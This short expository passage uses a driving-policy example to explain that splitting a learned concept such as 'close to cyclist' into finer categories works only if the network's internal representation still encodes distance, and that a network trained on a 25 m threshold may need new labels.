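In a driving policy, this kind of splitting might divide "close to cyclist" into near and very near. It would work only if the numbers representing that concept still contained the distance. A network trained only to decide whether the cyclist is within 25 m may have discarded the exact distance, and the engineer would then need new labels.
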